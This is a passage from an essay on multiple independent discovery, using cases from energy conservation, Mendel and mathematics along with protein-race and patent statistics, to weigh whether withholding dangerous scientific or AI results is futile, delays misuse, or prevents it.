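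But a long tail does not mean that discoveries are inevitable. Li and colleagues treat lone genius and historical necessity as the only two options, so in their framing evidence against genius counts as evidence for necessity. Simonton had offered chance as an explanation because it requires neither genius nor necessity.

The shape of the tail describes only discoveries that people made, and mostly those they made more than once. To show that breakthroughs usually come in multiples, one would also have to know how many had a single finder. These can be counted for proteins, because almost every finished structure goes into the archive. Clancy reports in *How common is independent discovery?* that the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found multiple independent discovery in only 2.9 per cent of proteins there. The archive can therefore contain hundreds of multiples, with a long tail,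 even when the great majority of its entries are singletons.

A long tail of discoveries with many finders may even occur alongside more nulltons, the problems that nobody solves. The unequal chances in Simonton's simulations did not change the distribution of finders, but wider inequalities would. In a set of problems averaging one finder each, half might be neglected, with a mean of 0.2, and half crowded, with a mean of 1.8. Discoveries with six or more finders would then be nearly nine times as common as they would be if every problem had a mean of one. The share of nulltons would also rise, from 37 to 49 per cent, because so few people would succeed in the neglected half.

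The overall average is then a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to withhold a result. The chance that somebody else will find the answer is about 83 per cent for a problem in the crowded half and 18 per cent for one in the neglected half.

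## The view that many multiples are not the same discovery

Merton's and Simonton's counts of multiple discoveries depend on someone's judgment that different people made the same discovery. Merton wrote of scientists independently making "similar discoveries", but similar results may still differ in ways that matter. Some historians argue that many of the people listed together worked on different problems and reached different conclusions, and that later writers gave their results a common name. If they are right, true multiples are rarer than the lists indicate.

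### Twelve versions of energy conservation

According to the principle of energy conservation, energy can change form, for example from motion into heat, but the total stays the same. In a 1959 paper, the historian Thomas Kuhn named twelve people who had each grasped essential parts of this principle in the first half of the nineteenth century. The paper became a standard reference on simultaneous discovery, although in it Kuhn denied that all twelve had found the same thing. He saw instead "the rapid and often disorderly emergence of the experimental and conceptual elements" of a later theory (quoted in Whitty, 2018, *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*).

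Katzir (2019), in *Employment Before Formulation*, describes how Kuhn divided his twelve "pioneers". Only Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann Helmholtz combined a general principle with quantitative applications. Four others dealt only with the exchange of heat and mechanical work, and the remaining four had no quantitative concept of energy.

Some of the twelve held views that contradict energy conservation. The French engineer Sadi Carnot treated heat as a fluid that does work by passing from a hot body to a cold one, as water does by falling through a mill. In the theory he published in 1824, the engine uses up none of the heat, but energy conservation requires it to use up some. The historians Peter Bowler and Iwan Morus note in *The Conservation of Energy* (2020) that Carnot changed his mind in manuscripts he never published. The Danish engineer Colding believed that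 thinking consumed the forces of nature. *Conservation and controversy* (Kragh 2009) explains that he concluded the total of these forces was falling as intellectual life developed.

In 1970 the historian Yehuda Elkana argued that these people reached different results because they asked different questions. According to Katzir, Elkana distinguished an English group, which studied how efficiently one mechanical power could be converted into another, from a mostly German group, which asked where animals get their heat and whether anything in nature is conserved. Helmholtz's mathematical law came out of the German group's work.

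The pioneers may not have been independent either. *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, extends the list to twenty people and concludes that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their work. It also concludes that Mayer's papers of 1842 and 1845 were much better known than historians have realised.

Elkana's case against calling this a single discovery is strong if a discovery is a set of ideas, but weaker if it is something people can use. Katzir shows that scientists obtained new results from vague notions of conservation decades before anyone defined energy. Michael Faraday, for example, had no quantitative concept of energy, but he argued that contact between two metals could not by itself produce a battery's current, because some chemical action had to produce it.

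Colding and Joule also measured the same quantity. Joule stirred water with a paddle wheel driven by falling weights and reported in 1845 that the work done by 890 pounds falling one foot would warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit. Colding measured the heat produced by friction, and his 1847 result corresponds to 3.7 joules per calorie. The modern value is about 4.19, so Colding's figure was 12 per cent too low and Joule's 14 per cent too high. An engineer who wanted to know roughly how much a brake would heat up could have used either figure without sharing Colding's beliefs about the mind.

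### Broad labels and central messages

The economist Jacob Schmookler objected in *Invention and Economic Growth* (1966) that lists of multiple inventions use labels so broad that different devices count as one. For example, in the 1780s James Rumsey's steamboat moved by forcing out a jet of water, while John Fitch's had rows of mechanical oars. Robert Fulton later used paddle wheels. Under the label "steamboat," these count as one invention with three inventors, though they would count as three inventions if the list described their mechanisms.

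Both lists are accurate, so the number of multiples depends partly on how specifically the list-maker describes each invention. Almost any invention counts as a multiple if the description is broad enough, but a sufficiently detailed description rules out every multiple, because no two people build exactly the same machine. Schmookler's objection therefore weakens any argument that uses the number of entries on a list to measure how inevitable inventions are.

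Another economist, Don Patinkin, proposed a stricter test in the early 1980s, under which two works contain the same discovery only if it is the central message of both. A passing remark does not count, since a reader who already knows the later theory can find hints of it almost anywhere. An author who makes an idea central has seen that it matters, and is likely to develop it and tell others.

Patinkin applied the test to John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936, which explained how an economy can settle at a level of output that leaves many people out of work. Other economists had credited the same theory to Michał Kalecki in Poland and to a group in Sweden known as the Stockholm School. Patinkin rejected both claims because the central messages of Kalecki and the Stockholm School were different from Keynes's. Kalecki, for instance, was mainly explaining the business cycle. *Keynes's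 German Contenders 1932-1944*, a study of other economists with a claim to Keynes's ideas, objects that Patinkin's emphasis on the central message neglects the established sociological theory of knowledge.

The test is a sensible way to award credit but a poor way to decide whether dangerous knowledge is already public, because a method described in an appendix is as available to readers as one announced in the title.

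### Mendel and the botanists of 1900

In the usual account, which Kroeber relied on, three botanists independently rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity in 1900. Mendel had crossed peas that differed in a single trait, such as having yellow or green seeds. The first hybrids all had yellow seeds, but when these plants fertilised themselves, about a quarter of the next generation's seeds were green. Mendel explained this three-to-one ratio by supposing that a hybrid carries an element for each colour and that the two separate when it forms its sex cells. Later biologists called this segregation.

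The Dutch botanist Hugo de Vries had the strongest experimental basis of the three. During the 1890s he crossed plants of more than thirty species and saw the hidden trait reappear in about a quarter of the second generation. His first published report in 1900 did not mention Mendel. In a longer one, he wrote that he had learned of Mendel's paper only after finishing most of his experiments. But Brannigan (1979) notes in *The Reification of Mendel* that the American botanist L. H. Bailey had sent de Vries an article in 1892 that listed Mendel's paper.

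De Vries later said he had found the laws in 1896. But in 1897 he published ratios of two to one and four to one, and by 1900 he was giving both as three to one. He may have corrected them after reading Mendel, or he may have collected better data, since three to one is the true ratio. Either way, the earlier figures make it doubtful that he had the laws in 1896.

Carl Correns, in Germany, said that the explanation came to him "like a flash" as he lay awake one morning in the autumn of 1899, and that he read Mendel some weeks later. Rheinberger (1995), in *When Did Carl Correns Read Gregor Mendel's Paper?*, found a page of Correns's notes on Mendel that records the three-to-one ratio and is dated 16 April 1896, when Correns's own experiments with peas were just beginning. Rheinberger thinks that Correns disregarded the note at first and may have forgotten it, because he was studying a different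 question, how pollen affects the appearance of the seed it fertilises.

According to Brannigan, Erich von Tschermak, in Austria, noticed segregation and the ratios independently, but he too read Mendel, in the winter of 1899 to 1900, before he published. The John Innes Centre's *Revealed; A 110-year-old secret about one of Mendel's rediscoverers* reports that his older brother Armin, a physiologist, also helped him, discussing Mendel, de Vries and Correns with him and advising him on his publications.

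None of the three is therefore a secure case of independent rediscovery. Correns wrote in 1925 that whether people had found the laws anew or had read Mendel and repeated his experiments was "an indifferent matter for science". But the difference matters a great deal for secrecy. Apart from changing whom the laws are named after, Mendel would have had little effect by withholding his paper unless the three needed it, in which case he could have delayed them.

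Brannigan makes the more radical claim that scientists in 1900 constructed Mendel's discovery rather than finding it again. He argues that Mendel was working on an older question, whether crossing plants could produce new species, and Mendel's paper ends with other people's attempts to turn one species into another. The paper was also not entirely unknown before 1900. A German handbook of 1881 cited his work on peas fifteen times, but presented it as more evidence that hybrids revert to the parental forms.

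Brannigan traces the change in Mendel's reputation to a quarrel over priority. Correns received de Vries's report on 21 April 1900 and had his own paper ready by the next evening. By calling the result "Mendel's Law", he denied priority to de Vries as well as to himself. In England, William Bateson then used Mendel's work against colleagues who believed that evolution proceeds by small, continuous changes. De Vries, however, told Bateson in 1901 that Mendelism was an exception to the general rule of crossing.

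This explains well why Mendel became famous in 1900, but it doesn't show that his result was a different one. Moore, in *The "Rediscovery" of Mendel's Work*, even claims that Mendel's paper announced no major findings. Yet Brannigan himself credits Mendel as the first to record the ratios for these crosses and explain them by segregation. He also mentions a Russian student, I. Schmalhausen, who read the paper by 1874 and apparently understood both points. Van Dijk, Weissing and Ellis (2018), in *How Mendel's Interest in Inheritance Grew out of Plant Improvement*, also dispute the background, connecting Mendel's work to the practical breeding of better plants.

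Patinkin's test is awkward to apply to Mendel and de Vries. If Brannigan is right about Mendel's purpose, segregation was not his central message, so by this test he did not discover it. De Vries made segregation the main point of his papers in 1900 but a secondary matter in his book on mutation, so whether he passes depends on which work we read. But anyone who had studied Mendel's paper in 1866 could have predicted that about a quarter of the second generation's peas would be green.

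### Checking sameness theorem by theorem

Deciding whether two people found the same thing is easier in mathematics, because a theorem has an exact statement. Whitty suggests studying multiples of individual theorems, rather than asking whether several people discovered something as broad as calculus.

Some multiples pass this check easily because the discoverers found the same specific result, not just results that share a broad label. The Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used to add up powers of whole numbers, appeared in a posthumous work by Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and in one by Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713. In 1619, Johannes Kepler classified the semiregular tilings, which are patterns of regular polygons that fit together in the same way at every corner. Others classified them again in 1887, 1905 and 1907, the last of them an Italian entomologist.

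Other pairs of theorems only overlap. The max-flow min-cut theorem states that the most a network of pipes can carry equals the capacity of its narrowest bottleneck. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported it in 1954, and Anton Kotzig proved a restricted version in Bratislava in 1956. In the early 1970s Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow reached results that Whitty calls "roughly equivalent". Cook dealt with deciding whether a solution exists, and Levin with finding one. A reader could learn from either result that a fast method for one hard puzzle would give fast methods for a huge range of others.

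Whitty is sceptical of explaining such coincidences by saying that the time was ripe. He thinks this explanation is fair for the max-flow theorem, which engineers had apparently been assuming without proof. He finds it too easy for Cook and Levin, because they came to the problem through different mathematical traditions and it doesn't explain how those traditions met.

Even results that match exactly can differ in their effects. In 1979 Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of objects. Most of the theorem was already in a book that Camille Jordan published in 1870. The mathematician Peter Cameron, quoted by Whitty, suggests that nobody pursued it because it had little use until mathematicians could combine it with a classification of the basic building blocks of finite groups.

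### The sameness that matters for secrecy

A historian awarding credit wants to know whether two people had the same idea, but a functionally equivalent result is enough to undermine secrecy, because it lets an outsider produce the effect that the secret was meant to protect. If the British navy had kept paddle wheels secret, Rumsey's jet and Fitch's oars would still have moved a boat upstream.

How many results count as equivalent depends on the effect required. All three designs could move a boat, but fewer could carry passengers at a profit. Similarly, there may be many routes to a weak version of a weapon but only one or two to a version worth using.

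Outsiders can achieve a secret result much sooner if more than one method produces it. Suppose five methods produce the same effect, and outsiders have a 2 per cent chance each year of finding each one. Over ten years, they have about an 18 per cent chance of finding the withheld method, but about a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five. A historian who counted only rediscoveries of the same method would put the risk at less than a third of its true level. This calculation assumes that each method is found independently. If all five needed the same missing instrument, the risk would be lower.

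But people may also find a result without seeing its use. Correns had the three-to-one ratio in his notes for three years before he saw what it meant. GCHQ, the British intelligence agency where public-key cryptography was first discovered, did not see everything the discovery could do. Disputes over who invented backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, are partly about whether an early author had only the formula or also saw what it was for. If only one finder in four recognises the use, the 64 per cent in the example falls to about 22 per cent.

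That lower figure is reassuring only if the other finders keep their results to themselves. Once somebody publishes a result without seeing its use, a later reader may see it, as Correns eventually did with Mendel's. Published results can also go unnoticed. O'Nan and Scott had to work out for themselves a theorem that had been largely in print for more than a century. But the person keeping the secret can no longer control whether anyone reads the published result.

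## Whether withholding is futile, useful as delay, or able to prevent

Some people think withholding a discovery is futile, some think it gains useful time, and some think it can prevent the discovery from spreading. These views conflict less than they seem to, because their supporters often have different rediscoverers in mind.

### The case that secrecy is futile and costly

Some of the harshest critics of secrecy had worked on secret programs themselves. The Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the US Department of Defense, set up a task force on secrecy whose members included Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb. The task force guessed that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, and advised the department not to rely on vital information staying secret for more than one year. It argued that a reasonably sophisticated group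 can easily discover some kinds of technical information for itself once it decides the effort is worthwhile. Britain and China both developed hydrogen weapons fairly quickly, despite elaborate American and Soviet precautions.

These figures cover spying and leaks as well as independent discovery, so they don't measure how long rediscovery takes. The task force also claimed that nobody had ever kept a truly important discovery secret, citing the discovery that an atomic bomb can be made to work. But the United States revealed that fact itself when it used the bomb, so countries that built their own bombs afterwards already knew it could be done.

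The task force made a stronger case that secrecy harms the country that practises it. Classification stifles criticism, and secret laboratories were finding it harder to recruit able scientists. The American lead in microwave electronics and computing grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and work on nuclear reactors sped up after a similar decision in the 1950s. The task force thought the department could classify perhaps 90 per cent less technical information. Some members favoured complete openness, though the group as a whole judged this impractical.

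The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz generalised the argument in a 1989 essay. *Thoughts on the Weapon of Openness* summarises his view that the long-term harms of secrecy outweigh its benefits even in a contest with an adversary, so open societies will tend to have better technology. The task force's examples fit this, but they are all successes, and both computing and reactors might have grown quickly anyway. Openness can also speed up a field without making it safer.

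Secrecy may also keep defenders ignorant. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, the nerve poison that causes botulism, and believed that no existing antitoxin worked against it. They withheld the toxin's genetic sequence to make it harder to produce as a weapon. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, point out that this also severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin did neutralise the toxin, a discovery that secrecy had probably delayed.

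### "If I don't publish, someone else will"

Scientists often apply the futility argument to their own responsibility. The philosopher Jonathan Glover described a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons (*Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, 2003, a Polish translation of his 1975 paper). The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that somebody else will do it if he doesn't.

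Glover judged acts by their consequences, so he accepted that an act which truly makes no difference is not wrong. But he thought such acts are rarer than people suppose. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper, explains his idea of a spiral, in which one person's act encourages others to follow. Voters who desert a losing party, for example, give other voters a reason to desert it too. A scientist who publishes a dangerous method may similarly weaken his colleagues' restraint, even if the method would have become known anyway.

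The philosopher Bernard Williams objected to judging acts only by their results. In his best-known example, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor named Jim shoots one of them. Williams thought Jim's integrity matters because killing someone is different from failing to stop another person from killing. On this view, a weapons scientist remains responsible for his own work however many others would do it in his place.

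In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) turned the point about replacements into a calculation. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and the person who would otherwise have had her job would save nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. By the same reasoning, the difference made by publishing is mostly one of time. If a rival would have published eighteen months later, publishing now gives everyone the result eighteen months sooner, including people who will misuse it. That still does some harm, though less than giving them something they would never have had.

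The argument that "someone else will" is also weaker for discoveries than for jobs. An employer whose candidate turns down a popular job knows that it is vacant and appoints someone else, but a withheld discovery leaves no visible vacancy. The claim that someone else will make the discovery is therefore only a forecast, and to be useful it has to specify who will make it, how soon, and whether they will publish. Scientists are not well placed to make this forecast about their own results, because they want the credit and, as Merton's evidence on scientific races showed, fear being overtaken whether or not their rivals are close.

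In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, a study of whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) advise researchers deciding whether to publish to disregard the prospect that another group will, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Suppose five laboratories have found the same dangerous method, and each publishes because it expects the others to. All five then publish, although all might have preferred that none did. A shared rule could prevent this, but nearly everyone would have to keep it. If each laboratory has an 80 per cent chance of staying quiet, independently of the others, there is only a 33 per cent chance that all five will.

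Glover had doubts about asking "what if everyone did it?", because people can describe the same act in several ways. For example, a field might sensibly forbid its members to publish dangerous methods but allow publication when a rival's paper is about to be published. Shevlane and Dafoe's advice works best where researchers can agree on such a rule and enforce it. Ignoring a hostile government that is about to find the result would be a mistake, and Shevlane and Dafoe do take into account the chance that attackers will discover it themselves.

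### What a delay is worth

Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. The information may be detailed data, such as the blueprint of a bomb, or a general idea, which can be enough for a skilled developer. Bostrom also described an attention hazard, the risk of drawing attention to a dangerous possibility that is already public. By this reasoning, silence can be useful even after a second person has published, because most people who might misuse the information will not have noticed it.

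Bostrom's argument for delay concerns a country far ahead in military technology. If secrets leak faster as the gap widens, the country may be unable to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead. Inventing the next generation early would then bring both sides sooner to weapons that make war more destructive. If weapons also eventually reach a limit where nobody can improve them, the leader will lose its advantage once everyone gets there. It should therefore advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. This argument supports delaying discovery as well as publication, and it doesn't require the secret to last forever.

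Even the Defense Science Board's task force wanted to delay some disclosures. It favored keeping detailed drawings and manufacturing techniques secret while a weapon was under development, but warned that the lead would be temporary unless another advance followed. It also wanted weaknesses in existing weapons kept secret, especially until they were fixed. Teller, in *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*, prepared for a meeting in 1989, still wanted to keep precise details of military importance secret, but only for a limited time.

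How much a delay helps depends on what defenders can do with it. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, programmers can often repair a software flaw within weeks and send the repair to users over the internet, so a short period of secrecy is very useful. Locks are harder to repair. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out the master key of a large building from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system by hand in every building that used one, so a month's warning would have made little difference.

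Some weaknesses are too useful to remove, such as people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which criminals have exploited by using artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Shevlane and Dafoe think that many misuses of AI exploit social habits of this kind, so AI researchers should not assume that the short delays customary in software security will be enough. There is no adequate defence against nuclear weapons, and knowing the design of a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better shelter. Delay still has some value because it postpones the harm, even if nobody uses the time to prepare a defence.

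A delay can also make matters worse. Lewis and colleagues note that information may become more dangerous when the techniques needed to use it become cheaper. If only ten laboratories could use a result today, thousands of people might be able to use it by the time someone rediscovers it. Early disclosure could be safer if it led to a good defence in the meantime.

Public attempts at suppression risk showing an adversary which secrets are valuable. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference that he had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in his laboratory. A US advisory board later objected to his paper's publication, but by then the news was out, and the dispute drew more attention to it. Lewis and colleagues advise scientists to consider such risks before an experiment, when they can still decide not to do it.

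Someone also has to decide which results to delay. Kantrowitz, whom Bostrom quotes, observed that access to secrets gives officials status and power, so they have a motive to call publication dangerous. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022) accept censorship of some research that could enable catastrophic harm, but warn that regulators may use simplistic cost-benefit reasoning to justify restricting too much. Estimates of how soon others would find a result are easy to skew, either too early or too late.

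### Findings that nobody else is about to make

The view that withholding can work indefinitely applies to particular findings, not to knowledge in general. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an extreme "Einstein case", in which only a handful of the world's most capable scientists could produce the knowledge. Attackers would then have no prospect of discovering it themselves, and any who could apply it would depend on somebody else publishing it.

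A finding may also be safe because nobody thinks to look for it. Bostrom points out that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces "a vast search task" in choosing among them. He may never try the one that would have succeeded, even if it would have been easy to carry out. Accidental discoveries, which according to Lemley often have only one finder, may be safe for this reason.

Lewis and colleagues mention some possible examples of researchers withholding results. In 2001 an Australian team published an experiment meant to help control mouse populations. They had added a gene to the mousepox virus, and the altered virus killed vaccinated mice. This alarmed many readers, who feared that someone might alter smallpox, a related virus, in the same way. Stories then circulated of other researchers who had obtained surprising and possibly dangerous results, destroyed their virus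 stocks and published nothing.

If those stories are true, the researchers may have prevented some knowledge from spreading, though nobody can check how many did so or whether others later found the same things. Other teams could probably have made the mousepox discovery. Another group at the same institution argued that scientists could have predicted the result from what they already knew. The Australian government favoured publication partly because another team might add such a gene to a contagious virus without realising the danger. So even when a result surprises the team that finds it, other researchers may be able to find it too.

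### Rediscovery by whom

Yoshihiro Kawaoka, another prominent virologist, independently reached the same general conclusion about H5N1 as Fouchier at about the same time, using a different experiment. Someone who thinks secrecy is futile could cite this as evidence, since silence from one laboratory would not have stopped the other. But both men were experts with well-equipped laboratories, so their success does not show that a terrorist group could have done the same work.

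Shevlane and Dafoe say that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use a result but not to discover it. More capable people would find it anyway, and less capable people could not use it. So the same publication may make almost no difference to a government laboratory but give a small criminal group something it could not have found on its own.

Suppose five governments and a thousand individuals would like to misuse a method. If it stays secret, four of the governments and one of the individuals will discover it within ten years. If its discoverer publishes it, all five governments and fifty of the individuals will be able to use it. Publication therefore raises the number of dangerous users from five to fifty-five, even though most of the governments would have discovered the method anyway. If only governments could afford to use the method, publication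 would raise the number from four to five.

Much of the disagreement between the Defense Science Board and Lewis and colleagues comes from the different misusers they consider. The task force wrote that secrecy works best against "restrained friends or against incompetents", and that neither is a serious threat. That is reasonable for hydrogen bombs, which an incompetent group could not build even with instructions. Lewis and colleagues conclude that when there are many unskilled misusers, publishing even an easily rediscovered result can be risky, because many of them would never have found it themselves. When they expect misusers to be few and sophisticated, they are willing to share such results widely, since those misusers probably have them already.

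The makers of Grover, an AI system that writes fake news articles, justified releasing it by arguing that malicious people could easily build their own system and that studying the threat would help others defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe reply that one should consider all the likely wrongdoers, not only the most capable. They also distinguish between kinds of release. The ideas in a paper help experts who were already close to having them, while code helps less skilled people. A trained model's weights, the numbers that training produces, help people who cannot afford to train a model themselves. A laboratory can therefore publish an idea that rivals are about to reach while withholding the code and weights that would help everyone else.

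Even so, a single rediscovery may be enough to defeat withholding if the finder shares it with other attackers. A finder who tells nobody may be a hostile government with a use for the result, or a biologist who, like the original discoverer, thinks it too dangerous to publish.

Defenders may also rediscover methods. Shevlane and Dafoe note that large technology companies employ many AI researchers and will often be better placed than attackers to find a method independently. Publication then helps defenders less than its supporters expect. This does not help when the defenders are hospitals or small businesses.

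Whether secrecy is futile, gains useful time or lasts as long as needed therefore depends partly on who else could make the discovery, how soon they would make it and whether they would publish it. It also depends on whether the people most likely to misuse the result could find it on their own and, if not, whether they could use it once someone else published it. Finally, it depends on whether defenders can prepare in the time gained and whether they need to know the secret to do so.

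## How often discoveries are made more than once

Lists of famous multiples can't show how often a discovery is made more than once, because nobody knows how many discoveries the compilers chose from. Ogburn and Thomas listed 148 multiples. If those came from 300 discoveries, about half were multiples, but if they came from 15,000, only about one in a hundred was. To calculate a rate, a researcher has to start with a complete set of discoveries, such as every patent issued in a given period, and count how many were made more than once.

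Clancy, an economist who reviews research on innovation, collected studies of how often discoveries are made more than once. In most of them, no more than a few per cent of the discoveries in ordinary papers or patents were also made by someone else at about the same time. Among famous inventions, the share is closer to 40 per cent.

### Asking scientists whether a rival got there first

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. According to Clancy, 63 per cent said somebody had "anticipated" them at least once by getting to a result first, and 16 per cent said this had happened more than once. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current research.

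Clancy converts the last figure into a rate per project. If scientists are on average halfway through a project and the risk is constant, the chance of losing to a rival over a whole project is about 2.5 per cent. This is compatible with the 63 per cent, because at that rate a scientist has about a 63 per cent chance of losing at least once in forty projects. Most scientists can therefore remember losing to a rival, even though it seldom happens on any particular project.

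The 1.2 per cent represents only about 23 people, so the estimate is rough. It is probably too low, because scientists who dropped a project after seeing a rival's paper would no longer call it current research. But the scientists judged for themselves whether a rival had found the same thing, so some may have counted results that were only similar.

### Races to solve protein structures

Structural biology has better records. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each finished structure in the Protein Data Bank before publication. The archive keeps the deposit confidential until the paper appears, usually two to six months later, and releases it after a year if no paper has appeared. It therefore contains completed work that was never published in a journal.

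In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these dates to find races. They counted a race when two or more teams had deposited structures of the same or a very similar protein before any of them could see another's result. In one case, a team at the University of California, Irvine, deposited the structure of an enzyme bound to its partner protein on 27 March 2013. A team at Leiden University deposited an essentially identical structure a week later, before the archive released the Irvine structure in June.

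Among 67,297 projects from 1999 to 2017, Hill and Stein found 1,611 races involving 3,279 projects, or just under 5 per cent of the total. They estimated a 2.9 per cent chance that a project would lose such a race. Clancy gives 2.9 per cent as the share of proteins with more than one discoverer, but in the published paper it is a share of projects. The archive contains 30,153 groups of similar proteins, so very roughly one group in nineteen had a race for its first structure. That figure is more useful to someone with a secret because it indicates how many discoveries have a second finder.

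Both figures leave out many teams that were close behind. Hill and Stein's main count covers only losers who had already deposited a finished structure. In a second sample, limited to projects with a record of when the team collected its X-ray data, 979 teams lost after depositing and another 1,778 lost after collecting their data but before depositing. Including the second group would nearly triple the number of losers, but the count would still omit teams that gave up and deposited nothing. Hill and Stein also excluded ties and near-ties, which are some of the clearest multiples.

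They also asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just finished a very promising project and estimate the chance that a rival would publish first. The average answer was 27 per cent. The actual figure was 8.1 per cent for the most comparable projects, those in which a competing team published in one of three leading journals and the loser learned of it soon after depositing. Only 9 per cent of the biologists invited to take part replied, and those worried about rivals may have been more likely to do so. Still, the survey supports the suspicion that scientists who say "someone else will publish it" overestimate how close their rivals are, though they may be right that someone else would publish it within ten years.

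### New terms and papers cited as pairs

Deryc Painter and colleagues looked for multiple discoveries in the vocabulary of evolutionary medicine, which applies the theory of evolution to health and disease. According to Clancy, they compiled the technical words used in the field's articles from 1991 to 2006, then looked for new ones in articles from 2007 to 2011. They kept a new word only if it appeared again in a later year. Of the 3,488 words they kept, 197 (5.6 per cent) appeared in more than one paper in their first year.

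Clancy treats this figure as an upper limit because one author may have published two papers using the same new word, and he thinks 2 to 3 per cent is plausible. Most of the words came from other fields, so a match usually means that two papers borrowed the same concept at about the same time. Their conclusions may be quite different.

Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation at the business school INSEAD, takes it as a sign that two papers report the same finding if later authors often cite them together inside a single pair of brackets. He found 10,927 such pairs in PubMed, an index of biomedical research. The paired papers had similar texts and were published close together, often consecutively in the same issue of a journal.

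PubMed contained 29.3 million papers, so there were fewer than four pairs for every 10,000. But most papers could not have qualified, because each needed at least five citations and Bikard needed the full text of at least three later papers that cited both papers in a pair. Nobody knows what share of papers met these conditions. If it was one in ten, the rate would be about 0.4 per cent, and if it was one in a hundred, the rate would be nearly 4 per cent.

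Bikard told INSEAD Knowledge, the school's magazine, that his method depends on scientists' willingness to share credit between teams. It therefore misses a second discoverer whom later authors ignored. Hill and Stein point out that it also misses abandoned projects.

### Patents for the same invention

Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if somebody else applied first. When two parties claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had made it first. Ina Ganguli, Jeffrey Lin and Nicholas Reynolds collected all 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from roughly the same period, which gives about one decision for every 4,700 successful applications.

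This figure probably far underestimates how often two people make the same invention, because an interference requires both to seek a patent at about the same time. The count excludes inventors who give up after seeing a rival's patent and those who use the invention without trying to patent it. The independent inventors in Lemley's lawsuit figures often belong to the second group, since a patent holder can sue them whether or not they applied for a patent.

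Clancy gets a much higher figure from patent applications rejected because an earlier patent already covered the invention. Christopher Cotropia and David Schwartz studied 1.4 million patents issued from 1999 to 2007. Examiners cited about 14 per cent of them as grounds for such a rejection in applications filed over the following decade.

Many of those applicants had merely claimed too much and could narrow their claims. To allow for this, Clancy uses a study by Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman of another 1.4 million applications. Examiners rejected 56 per cent of these for lack of novelty at some point, and 32 per cent never became patents. Even if lack of novelty explained every failure, only 57 per cent of the novelty rejections (32 out of 56) would have prevented a patent. Taking 57 per cent of the 14 per cent gives about 8 per cent of patents reinvented within a decade.

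Clancy calls this the most that the data allow, but he gives it little weight. Some of the failed applicants were copying a patent they had read, which makes the figure too high, but it also leaves out inventors who searched the records first and gave up. The 57 per cent is also a share of applications rather than patents, and a patent that blocks several applications has several chances for one of them to fail.

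Even two inventors who didn't copy each other may not have worked independently. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied engineers who met about every two months to develop technical standards for mobile phones. The records of 77 meetings show who attended, and almost all inventions in the field are patented. Inventors were more likely to produce similar patents if they had received the same information about the technical problems to solve. The effect was stronger if they had attended the same meeting, which made similar patents up to about five times as likely.

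The result suggests that an organisation can help others find its secret without revealing it, by sending its engineers to discuss the problem at meetings. But attendance doesn't prove that two people talked, and engineers may choose a meeting because they already work on its subject.

### Potter's count of historic inventions

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Potter (2025) took the roughly 190 inventions that Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions dates between 1800 and 1970 and checked each for other inventors. The timeline's editors aim to include only inventions with a profound and lasting effect. Because the timeline contains inventions with one inventor as well as several, he could calculate the rate of multiple invention.

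Potter counted three kinds of parallel effort. The first was an earlier or separate description of the idea, provided it included a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a transistor-like device counts, although he probably never built one and almost certainly couldn't have with the materials of the time. The second was a serious attempt to make the invention, even if it failed. Wilhelm Ostwald's attempt to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, before Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch succeeded, counts because his approach was broadly right. The third was a success or near-success, such as the jet engines that Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain developed separately in the 1930s.

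Potter excluded efforts that seemed purely derivative. For example, Thomas Hancock developed a process for hardening rubber, but apparently only after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. Peter Durand seems only to have taken Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food and patented it in another country. But Potter didn't exclude people just because they might have known that others were working on the problem, and where historians described two efforts as independent, he generally accepted this without much further checking.

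On these criteria, 105 of the 190 inventions (55 per cent) had some kind of parallel effort, and 72 (38 per cent) had more than one success or near-success. Potter found no clear change in the overall rate between 1800 and 1970, though successes and near-successes may have become less common in the twentieth century. The rates were also similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical, electronic and medical inventions.

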